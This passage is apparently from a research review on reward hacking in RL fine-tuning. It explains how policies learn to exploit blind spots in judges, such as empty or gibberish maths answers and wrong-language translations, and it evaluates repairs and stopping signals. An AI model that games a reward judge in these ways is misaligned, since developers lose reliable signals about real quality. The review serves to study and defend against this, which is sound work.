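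The method can still work when many of its individual labels are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether reward errors across a batch of questions push the model in a shared direction. If they don't, they could largely cancel out while the correct votes add up. The model could then still improve on average, but not on questions where a wrong answer keeps winning the majority vote. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes training on each such question as a race between the leading answers in which one soon locks in, and it offers a way to predict before training which questions are still undecided.

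## Why are some blind spots exploited and others not?

A blind spot harms training only if the policy produces the error and the judge scores it above the policy's other outputs. Training can then make that error common, while an error that the judge merely does not penalize stays rare.

### From 1% to 99% in three rounds

Suppose 1% of a model's translations contain an error that the judge scores above everything else. In best-of-n fine-tuning with n = 8, the error wins whenever it appears among the eight samples. If the error's current share is p, its share of the winning translations is

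p′ = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

If the model then fully imitates the winners, p′ becomes its new error rate. This rate rises from 1% to 7.7% after one round, 47% after two and 99% after three.

A tolerated error gains no advantage over correct translations. If the judge scores all eight samples equally, the winner is chosen at random, so the error's expected share stays at 1%. That share can rise a little if the policy also produces garbled text that the judge scores lower. If half of the samples are garbled, removing them roughly doubles the error's share to 2%, but it also doubles the share of correct translations, and neither share grows further once the garbled text is gone.

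The calculation assumes that the preferred error always wins, that it is equally likely for every source sentence, and that the model copies the winners perfectly. Real fine-tuning moves a model only part of the way toward the winners. If it moved the model a tenth of the way each round, the error rate would reach 1.7% after one round and take 12 rounds to exceed 50%.

A rarer error takes longer to become visible. With full imitation, an error that starts at one in 10,000 samples stays below 1% for two rounds and then reaches 5%, 34% and 96%. This may be why He and colleagues saw wrong-language and length errors surge only late in training. However, an error has to appear in a sample before it can spread. They drew 8,192 samples per round, so an error that rare had about a 56% chance of appearing in the first round.

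GRPO produces the same contrast. Suppose a group contains seven correct translations with equal scores and an eighth with a preferred error that scores slightly higher. The eighth translation's advantage is √7, or about +2.65, and each correct translation's advantage is about −0.38, however small the difference in score. If the eighth translation contains a tolerated error instead, all eight scores tie and every advantage is zero, so the group provides no learning signal.

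*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of flawed rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one proposed explanation is that the rule limiting the size of each update amplifies habits the model already has. If so, an error that the judge tolerates and that is already a strong habit might become more common even if the judge's scores don't favour it.

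### Exposure

Judges reward most real errors only some of the time. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether measurements made before training can predict which error a policy will exploit first. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answered maths problems, and a language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one. The study tracked 14 patterns of worthless answer, such as answers with no content, random characters and bare claims of correctness.

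For each pattern, they measured the judge's false-positive rate on 471 problems. They also measured the policy's propensity, which is how often it produces the pattern before training. The product of the two is the pattern's exposure. With 256 answers per training step, it gives the expected number of rewarded answers:

rewarded answers per step = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate

Suppose a policy produces one pattern in 2% of its answers and the judge wrongly accepts it 61% of the time. That gives 3.1 rewarded answers per step. A second pattern that appears in 1% of answers and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time gives only 2.3. The policy should exploit the first pattern first, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

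The patterns appeared in only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions so that every pattern had each share once. This changed how often the policy produced each pattern without changing the judges' false-positive rates.

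The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs with seven judges. Three runs were controls without planted patterns, and none of them led to exploitation. The policy came to exploit at least one pattern in 12 of the other 33 runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest false-positive rate in six and the highest propensity in two.

False-positive rate was better at identifying which patterns were exploited at all than which was exploited first. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one 94% of the time, and higher exposure 97% of the time. The advantage of exposure is therefore mainly in predicting which of several dangerous patterns will be exploited first.

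Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. A policy began to exploit its first pattern after a few hundred rewarded examples, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took. In the main runs, no policy began to exploit a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded answers per step.

The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent. Six further runs, each with its own starting policy, provide a stricter test. In these, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure gave a different prediction from either false-positive rate or propensity, and recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure correctly identified the first pattern in all six runs.

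Two of those runs used nearly the same numbers as the example above. The planted shares were 2% and 1%, but the measured propensities were about 2.1% and 0.4–0.6%, which gave exposures of 3.3 and 1.4 in one run and 3.4 and 0.9 in the other. In both runs the policy exploited the 2% pattern first, at steps 60 and 50 respectively. The timing formula had predicted about step 80, so both were early but within the recorded range.

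### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Every case of exploitation in the main runs involved hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, compared with five to seven for easy problems. Of 12 matched pairs of runs, seven showed exploitation only on the hard problems, and none showed it only on the easy ones. Yet the judges accepted 14.7% of worthless answers on hard and easy problems alike.

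The difference lies in how much GRPO rewards each acceptance. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets the advantage

A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

The 7 and 8 appear because this version of GRPO divides by seven instead of eight when it calculates the standard deviation. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of answers to hard problems, which gave each accepted answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted 61–67% of answers to easy problems, for an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. A worthless answer accepted on a hard problem therefore counted about 2.6 times as much as one accepted on an easy problem.

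Rejections matter as well, because a rejected answer gets a negative advantage. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability F, the pattern's average advantage is proportional to

(F − q) / √(q(1 − q))

This is positive only when F is greater than q, so a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's average output.

A hypothetical pattern with a propensity of 4% and a false-positive rate of 50% has an exposure of 5.1 rewarded answers per step, regardless of the problem. On hard problems, where q is 0.22, the formula gives +0.68, so training makes the pattern more common. It gives −0.29 on easy problems, where q is 0.64, so the pattern becomes rarer. In the real runs, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not become common on easy problems.

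Lyu and colleagues multiply this average advantage by propensity to get a score they call expected advantage. It also ranked the first exploited pattern highest in all 12 runs, and it separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did. The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

### Later takeovers and masked patterns

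Exposure describes the policy before training, so it doesn't predict what happens after the first pattern spreads. As that pattern makes up more of each group, the judge's average acceptance rate moves toward the pattern's own false-positive rate. After that, only responses that the judge accepts even more often can become more common.

In the example with rates of 61% and 90%, the average moves toward 61%, and the second pattern can take over if the policy still samples it. In one of the two runs, it did so within 20 steps of the first pattern's rise. In the other, the second pattern had already vanished from the policy's answers, so the first was not displaced. A second pattern rose in six runs overall, each time with a higher false-positive rate than the first. False-positive rate may therefore predict better than exposure which pattern a long run ends up with.

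Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with one pattern masked by a program that always rejected it. In two runs, they masked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy first exploited the same pattern as in the original run. In the other two, they masked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first, and the policy switched to a different one after delays of only 10 and 20 steps.

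Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the four masked runs, while false-positive rate did so in none. In the run where exposure failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the policy's average answer 26% of the time, so the policy had almost nothing to gain from using that pattern.

### When the more accurate judge is the one that fails

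A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't reveal these differences. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems. A program compared each answer with the answer key, and a language model then judged the answers that the program rejected. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in this role with a version of it that they had fine-tuned to check answers.

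On answers that the program had not accepted, fine-tuning the judge raised the share of correct answers it recognized from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply while GPT-4o's verdicts on the same policy became less favorable. The policy had learned to write single characters or long stretches of gibberish. The original judge's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts, and the policy trained with it reached a higher best average on maths benchmarks, 57.3 versus 55.6.

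However, the original judge also had blind spots, accepting 24% of empty answers and 21% of gibberish in separate tests. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to find them. The fine-tuned judge accepted more empty answers (30%) but less gibberish (11%), so even the average acceptance rate for a type of answer was a poor predictor of what the policy would learn.

One reason is that a policy repeats particular answers, whose false-positive rates can differ widely from the average for their type. Lyu and colleagues found differences of up to 67 points. They tested the same two judges with the same starting policies. The fine-tuned judge accepted two contentless answers on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. A difference between the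 judges can therefore explain the pattern without assuming that the policy was too weak, although the policy in the earlier study was larger and had no planted answers.

A third judge, xVerify, gives its verdict without first writing its reasoning. It accepted almost none of the worthless answers, and neither team saw a policy exploit it.

### How far the result carries

Lyu and colleagues' experiments cover one small policy, 300 training steps and maths problems with whole-number answers. Planting the patterns shows that raising the propensities can cause exploitation, but not how often a policy would start producing such answers by itself. The detectors also checked only for known patterns, and a larger policy might find others.

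The evidence that higher doses cause more exploitation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), but other work supports the general idea. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the harm from a flawed reward depends less on how often the errors occur than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them, although 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also reports that an audit before training can predict what kind of run a flawed checker will produce.

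The largest gap in this evidence for reference-free judges is that all seven judges were given the correct answer. A judge without it may accept many ordinary wrong answers, so a worthless answer would have to pass more often before training favored it. A grader as lenient as Qwen3-4B was in Zhou's experiment would accept about 70% of the original policy's answers to the hard problems, although only 17% of those answers were correct. Training would then reinforce empty answers only if they passed more than 70% of the time. The greater danger would be a style of ordinary wrong answer that the judge is especially likely to accept, as happened in that experiment.

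### What exposure leaves out

Exposure describes each error separately, but an error can also spread because it tends to accompany correct answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimals, using a deliberately flawed checker that accepted any answer containing a certain word or phrase. When the checker accepted a word associated with computer code, Qwen3-1.7B ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker, because it began writing imitation code with made-up results. With a polite opening word, accuracy was 64.3%, since the model could add the word and still solve the problem.

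The starting frequency mattered too. Common phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers usually caused a collapse, while rare ones faded away. Rare phrases that tended to accompany correct answers could still spread, because training on correct answers made them more common. When the checker rewarded the code word only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes this route mathematically. An update that favors correct answers over rejected ones can favor accepted errors even more if those errors have the correct answers' features to a greater degree. In translation, for example, training against garbled text might promote fluent mistranslations as well as fluent correct translations. An error could then become more common even if it starts out too rare to be rewarded often.

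A blind spot is also more likely to be exploited when one habit earns rewards on many prompts. In *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026), a small model learned 64 single-digit multiplications. The checker always accepted one wrong answer per problem, so its error rate stayed the same, but the number of problems that shared the same accepted wrong answer varied. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same one, it ended at 16% on average.

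The model uses the same weights for every problem, so when the judge rejects an answer on one problem, training makes that answer less likely on all of them, and accepting it has the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems with the same accepted answer made almost no difference. The 16% average comes from ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%. At a higher learning rate, the shared wrong answer became more likely in all ten runs.

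### Applying the account to translation

The following explanation is an inference, because the translation studies did not measure propensity or expected advantage before training. Quality estimators score outputs instead of accepting or rejecting them, so the closest equivalent of expected advantage is how often the policy makes an error, multiplied by the average advantage of the outputs that contain it.

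| Error | Does the policy produce it? | Score compared with the policy's other outputs | Does one habit work for many sentences? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-target output | Often, in languages it handles badly | Often higher | Yes | Grows |
| Untranslated copy | Easily, by repeating the input | Higher in some directions | Yes | Grows in those directions |
| Omission | Often | Slightly lower, or higher if the judge favors short text | Yes | Depends on the judge |
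| Wrong name or number | Sometimes | Equal or slightly lower | Mostly no | Persists without taking over |
| Bizarre extra word | Almost never | Sometimes higher | Possibly | Doesn't appear |

Off-target output meets every condition. Liu and colleagues found it in about 8% of their model's translations before training. If it were spread evenly, nearly half of all groups of eight translations would contain at least one example. It can also score well. For one English sentence meant to be translated into Chinese, MetricX gave a Korean translation −2.36 and an English paraphrase −3.08, where 0 is perfect, so either could outscore a poor Chinese translation.

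Clumsy attempts were probably common, because the researchers had left out translation directions the model already handled well. Their training data therefore resembles the hard problems in the maths experiments.

By contrast, the judge usually scores a wrong name about the same as the right one or slightly lower, so the error brings little or no extra reward. Wrong names in different sentences also have little in common, so the updates are less likely to reinforce each other. A general habit, such as replacing unfamiliar names with common ones, could still spread if the judge scored familiar names higher.

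In He and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA improved while NLLB got much worse, with the same judge and the same low-resource languages. This contrast also fits the account, since the risk would depend on the policy as well as the judge. But NLLB trained for 20 rounds instead of 10 and at ten times the learning rate, so its tendencies before training may not be the reason it got worse.

### What would refute it

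A direct test would be to sample groups of translations from the starting policy, have people mark the errors, and calculate each error's propensity and average advantage under the judge. If the account is right, the errors with the largest product of propensity and average advantage should grow first. The account would be wrong for translation if wrong names had an average advantage of zero or below and still spread early in several runs, while off-target output had a large positive product and stayed rare. A slow rise in wrong names alongside better fluency would be weaker evidence against the account, because it could come from features that translations with wrong names share with good translations.

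Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' results can test this account. Their reward did not check the output language, yet their models improved in all 13 languages. This fits the account if the starting models rarely wrote in the wrong language, or if the reward scored such outputs below the models' other attempts. If new samples from the starting models were often in the wrong language and those samples earned above-average rewards, the account would have failed to predict this result.

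## Which repairs work, and what do they break?

Most repairs are meant to lower the score a judge gives to an error, while a few only warn the developer to stop training before the error spreads.

### Rejecting outputs by rule

He and colleagues added a simple rule to their best-of-8 fine-tuning and called the result RAFT+. The new reward is

- r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y) − P, if |y|/|x| lies outside [L, U] or y is in the wrong language
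- r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y), otherwise

Here r is the judge's score, |y|/|x| is the length of the translation divided by the length of the source, and L and U are fixed limits. A language identification program checks the language. The penalty P is infinite, so an output that breaks the rule can't be selected.

In the worst setting, NLLB on low-resource languages with the DA version of COMET-QE, the rule raised the final BLEURT score from 41.4 to 65.9. It improved the final score in seven of the eight settings that used either version of COMET-QE and lowered it by 0.1 points in the other.

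The rule lowered scores in translation directions that were already doing well. In the run it repaired, English to Ukrainian ended at 71.3 instead of 72.5. In a high-resource run, NLLB's English-to-Chinese score started at 69.1 and ended at 67.9 with the rule, compared with 68.9 without it. The length limits also reject good translations of unusual length, which may explain part of the loss. Another possible cause is that each model learned four directions at once and improved most where the reward was easiest to raise.

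Professional translators compared LLaMA's translations before and after QE training with the rule. They rated the trained model's translations equal or better in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. The study didn't include a model given QE training without the rule, so it supports the training method as a whole but doesn't show how much the rule contributed.

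He et al. acknowledge that the rule can miss hallucinations and that language identification is unreliable for languages with very little data. A wrong name also passes, because it doesn't change the language and usually doesn't change the length. Blocking one error may also just lead the policy to another, as happened when Lyu et al. masked a pattern in their maths experiments.

### Checking that the translation covers the source

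Liu and colleagues kept the language check and added a measure of whether the words of the source and the translation match up. Their WALAR reward is

- r(x, y) = −25, if y is in the wrong language
- r(x, y) = MetricX(x, y) + 20 × F1(x, y′), otherwise

The −25 is the lowest score that MetricX can give. The text y′ is the translation with any passages in another language masked out.

To calculate F1, a multilingual model turns each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. A program links a source word to a translated word when each is a close enough match for the other. With W links, m source words and n translated words, precision is W/n and recall is W/m. F1 combines them:

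F1 = 2W / (m + n)

If a 12-word source has a 12-word translation and every word has one link, F1 is 1. If the translation drops three words, F1 falls to 18/21, or 0.86, and the reward falls by 2.9 points. If it keeps everything but adds six unsupported words, F1 falls to 24/30, or 0.80, and the reward falls by 4 points. Both drops are larger than many MetricX differences between good and bad outputs, so they can change which output gets the higher reward.

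In this example, dropping "not" would lower the score by about 0.9 points, the same as dropping any other word. Writing 41 instead of 14 probably wouldn't lower it at all, because the two numbers are still each other's closest match, and the same is likely true of a wrong name. Liu and colleagues didn't test either case, but there is little reason in the design to expect word alignment to fix them.

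Word alignment also created a new problem by rewarding translations that mixed in source words, since a copied word matches itself perfectly. The ordinary language identifier often missed the mixture, so Liu and colleagues added MaskLID, a program that finds passages in a second language. They mask those passages before checking the language and counting the alignment links, so copied words get no credit. Masking might also remove credit for a name correctly left in its original spelling.

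In the ablation, the same model was trained with parts of the reward removed, which shows what word alignment adds. With the language check alone, spBLEU was below the original model's. Adding word alignment raised it from 12.38 to 18.11 for translation out of the seven test languages and from 13.71 to 20.87 for translation into them, both above the original model's scores. The share of wrong-language outputs stayed low, at 4.4%, but xCOMET fell by about half a point.

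From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, human annotators preferred the WALAR model in 42% of cases and the original model in about 24%. From English to Kannada, they preferred the WALAR model in 51% and the original in about 10%. This is good evidence that the full reward improved translation in these two directions. But the annotators didn't rate a model trained without word alignment, so the evidence for that component comes from automatic metrics.

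### How much weight alignment should have

Liu and colleagues also varied the weight on F1. The table gives average scores on a validation set, and higher is better in every column. MetricX and xCOMET used references here.

| Weight on F1 | spBLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
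| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

They chose a weight of 20, which gave the best spBLEU. They consider spBLEU more reliable for low-resource languages, and they expect training on MetricX to inflate scores from learned metrics. However, a weight of 5 gave the best xCOMET score and about 80% of the spBLEU gain.

MetricX may have fallen because word alignment removed translations that the metric had overrated, or because it made the translations too literal. spBLEU can't distinguish between these explanations, because it also favors close word matches. At a weight of 25, all three scores got worse, possibly because the model had begun to exploit the alignment score itself, but Liu and colleagues don't describe the outputs from that run.

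### Combining judges

Another approach is to average judges that make different mistakes. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues used

r(x, y) = ½ [LaBSE(x, y) + CometKiwi(x, y)]

where LaBSE measures how similar the source and the translation are in meaning. They intended it to guard against fluent translations that aren't faithful. On 5,060 translations into four languages, the two scores had a correlation of 0.53, so they do contain different information.

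Before training, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues tested five weightings of LaBSE and CometKiwi on sets of six translations of graded quality. Every weighting ranked the translations well, with average correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 in absolute value. For Yoruba, LaBSE alone did better than CometKiwi alone (0.94 versus 0.81). But they didn't train a model on either score alone, so their results can't show that combining the scores caused the gains in 13 languages. The combination also has an obvious gap, since neither judge checks whether the output is in the right language.

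Ye and colleagues combined two judges that differ more, BLEU and COMET. Their quality reward is the sum of the two scores, or −2 if the output has the wrong format. BLEU gives a vague paraphrase a low score even if COMET does not penalize it. With the combined reward, BLEU no longer fell during training but rose along with COMET in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. That rise is weak evidence of better translation because both metrics were part of the reward.

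BLEU should also help with names and numbers, since a wrong one won't match the reference. Amrhein and Sennrich's selection experiments support this, but Ye and colleagues didn't count these errors after training. Ye and colleagues' repair needs a reference for every training sentence, so developers who have only source text can't use it.

Larger ensembles also work only if at least one judge penalizes the error. Kovacs and colleagues found that human raters rated translations chosen by a varied ensemble above those chosen by any single metric tested. *In the Blind* found no such benefit on WMT25 data, where MetricX alone agreed with human rankings of systems slightly better than a mix of MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET did (0.29 versus 0.26). The mix gave most of its weight to MetricX, so this is a limited test of ensembles. Neither study trained a policy on the combined score.

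### Training the judge on planted errors

A developer can also try to remove the blind spot itself by adding artificial errors to the judge's training data. MetricX-24's training data includes artificial examples of fluent but unrelated translations and of translations with missing content. But training the LLaMAX model with MetricX-24 as the only reward still led it to write in the wrong language 92% of the time.

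More training examples might not have helped, because the judge's input doesn't include which language the user requested. If the examples label a good Korean translation as correct when the user asked for Korean and wrong when the user asked for Chinese, the judge can't tell the two cases apart. Examples can more easily teach the judge to reject a copy of the source, since a copy is nearly always wrong.

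The best available test for names and numbers comes from Amrhein and Sennrich, who retrained COMET on examples with artificial errors. This only partly fixed the name and number errors in the translations it selected. Amrhein and Sennrich didn't use the retrained model as a reward. Artificial errors may also differ from the ones translation systems make, a problem Geng and colleagues tried to reduce.

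Better accuracy on ordinary outputs isn't enough to show that fine-tuning has repaired a judge. In the maths experiments by Huang and colleagues, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original, but the policy exploited it more.

### Machine-made references

If human references don't exist, a developer can use machine translations as pseudo-references. *In the Blind* describes how its team built such a set for WMT26. Seven models translated 3,277 documents in 16 language pairs, and three quality estimators scored their translations.

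The first method chose the candidate with the best average rank under MetricX and CometKiwi. A language identifier marked 154 of the chosen documents as wrong-language, but nine of these were Indonesian documents it had mistaken for Malay. Of the 198 documents chosen for Belarusian, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian, and 51 of the 198 chosen for Kazakh were in Russian. Wrong-language documents typically beat the best candidate in the right language by only a small margin.

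The team then standardized the MetricX scores for each document and subtracted a penalty from candidates in the wrong language:

new score = standardized MetricX score − 3 × identifier's confidence

Under the penalty, a candidate that the language identifier marked as the wrong language with 90% confidence lost 2.7 standard deviations. The same identifier found no remaining wrong-language documents. When the team removed the penalty from the final method, 162 came back, and the average MetricX score improved by only 0.05 on its 25-point scale. The penalty does hurt Indonesian, because it also applies to correct translations that the identifier mislabels.

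Two other repairs did less well. Choosing among the top three candidates by how well they agreed with one another left 87 wrong-language documents, because several candidates can be in the same wrong language and agree. Having GPT-5.5 edit every selected translation left only 19, of which 18 were probably false alarms, but it rewrote more than 98% of the documents to fix an error in fewer than 5%.

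Fixing the language didn't make the judges good at choosing between translations. When the method kept a translation from a frontier model, human raters scored it within two points of the strongest WMT26 systems on a 100-point scale. When it kept one from an open model specialized in translation, the score was 14 to 17 points lower.

The finished set was still useful for comparing systems. On texts that also had a human translation, chrF agreed with the human ranking about equally well using pseudo-references (0.83) and human references (0.82). But GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the pseudo-references, ranked first by chrF and eighth by human raters. The team didn't test pseudo-references in training, but using them in a reward could pull a policy toward the wording and mistakes of the models that wrote them.

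### Dropping rubric criteria at random

Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout for graders that use rubrics. At each training step, a program removes a random share of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. All answers to the same prompt are judged on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

Dropout makes the reward noisier, especially for answers whose lead depends on a single criterion, but it doesn't change which answers are favored on average. Suppose one answer leads its group by four points on one criterion, while another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being kept, both answers have an expected lead of two points, but the standard deviation is two points for the first and one for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks,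 but they present this as an intuition rather than an established cause.

The table gives scores for Qwen3-8B from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not the training grader. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
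| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a much better model than using dropout and continuing to train. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to cover the important parts of an answer. Each condition had only one run.

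Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weakens dropout. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Block dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, so both disappear 50% of the time. It gave better scores late in training than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at all three model sizes. Neither version can penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

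### Repairing the rubric itself

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to find criteria missing from each rubric and repair the rubric before training starts. An attacker model writes an answer that earns full marks but contains a serious defect. A separate model confirms the defect, and another revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

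In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the added claim.

On pairs of answers where one was known to be better, rubrics written directly by a model favored the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the strongest existing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. When the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, accuracy was 71.7%, which suggests that writing concrete bad answers helps.

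They then used the rubrics as GRPO rewards for three small policies. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by less than two points. GPT-4.1 judged these benchmarks, including Arena-Hard, where needless refusals had scored highly in an earlier study. RubricArmor also led after adjusting scores for length and style, so simple padding is a less likely explanation. But the study didn't measure exploitation during training.

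The method requires many model calls per rubric, and a mistake by the model that confirms defects can end up in the rubric. An error like placing Paris in Asia is easy to detect, but an invented dose or date that none of the models can detect would probably remain after the repair.

Developers can also give more weight to criteria that penalize faults. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose rubrics gave such criteria only 8.6% of the weight, propose testing higher weights and new penalties. But extra weight on the existing criteria might not be enough. For the 14.9-point gain on content criteria in their medical run to cancel out against the 2.0-point loss on fault criteria, fault criteria would need about 88% of the total weight:

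0.12 × 14.9 ≈ 0.88 × 2.0

This suggests that the existing fault criteria detected little of the drop in quality, and that a better repair would add criteria for the specific false claims and padding that appeared. It isn't a prediction, because a policy trained with different weights would behave differently. Yang and colleagues mention RIFL, a method that adds a fixed set of penalties for known failures, but someone has to write those penalties.

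### Deciding when to stop

Because quality often peaks before the reward does, a developer can avoid much of the damage by stopping training at the right time. Developers usually find that point by checking outputs with a held-out judge. This works poorly when the held-out judge shares a flaw with the training judge, as He and colleagues suspect of COMET and COMET-QE, which both learned from WMT ratings. A judge from a different family may also share the flaw, since MetricX and CometKiwi both favored wrong-language documents in the pseudo-reference project.

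Simple counts can detect some of the errors that the judges miss. A program can track output length and the share of outputs in the requested language with very little compute. People have to read outputs to find errors that programs can't detect, and a small sample is often not enough to show that an error has become more common. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong names from 5% to 10% of translations, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need people to check roughly 435 outputs from each model.

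Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no other judge, called the self-internalization gap. It measures how differently the policy behaves with and without the rubric in its prompt. For each of 300 prompts, they sample ten answers from the policy while it can see the rubric. They then calculate how likely the same policy is to write each answer with and without the rubric:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

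If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.7 with it, the gap is −0.2. A gap closer to zero means that the policy answers more as it would if it were given the rubric, so it has learned more of the rubric's criteria.

Across the four main runs, the gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the reward from the panel of three stronger models. Two curves that rise and then level off often correlate strongly, so the timing of the peak is a more useful test. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel reward. The training grader's reward peaked at or near the end each time, so it was not useful as a warning.

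The signal can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept improving until the end, even though the panel, judging without the rubric, mostly preferred the original model. A developer who relied on the gap would have kept training. The method also needs a rubric that differs from prompt to prompt, so it doesn't carry over directly to a quality estimator.

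### Which errors the repairs cover

In the table, "measured" means the error, or a close proxy for it, decreased in a study. "Expected" means the repair should lower the score the error receives, but none of these studies counted the error after the repair. The rubric repairs apply to answers rather than translations.

| Repair | Wrong language or copied source | Missing content | Large additions | Wrong name or number | Small invented detail |
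|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and language rule | Measured | Only if the output is too short | Only if the output is too long | No | No |
| Language check with word alignment | Measured | Expected | Measured through length and spBLEU | Probably not | Slightly, if it adds words |
| LaBSE with CometKiwi | No explicit check | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| BLEU with COMET, using references | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected, but weakly |
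| Judge trained on planted errors | Copies only, without a language input | Expected | Expected | Measured in selection, not in training | Untested |
| Language penalty when choosing pseudo-references | Measured in selection | No | No | No | No |
| Rubric dropout | n/a | Measured through false credit | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| RubricArmor | n/a | Expected | Expected | Only if a model recognizes it | Only if a model recognizes it |

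The largest gap is in the last two columns, as none of the training studies measured whether a repair reduced wrong names, wrong numbers or small invented details in a policy's outputs. To catch wrong numbers, a developer could add a program that compares the digits in the source and the translation, but it would need to allow for converted units, different date formats and numbers written as words. Names are harder to check because their correct spelling often changes between languages. Small invented details may have no visible feature in common, so a judge has to compare each claim with the source.
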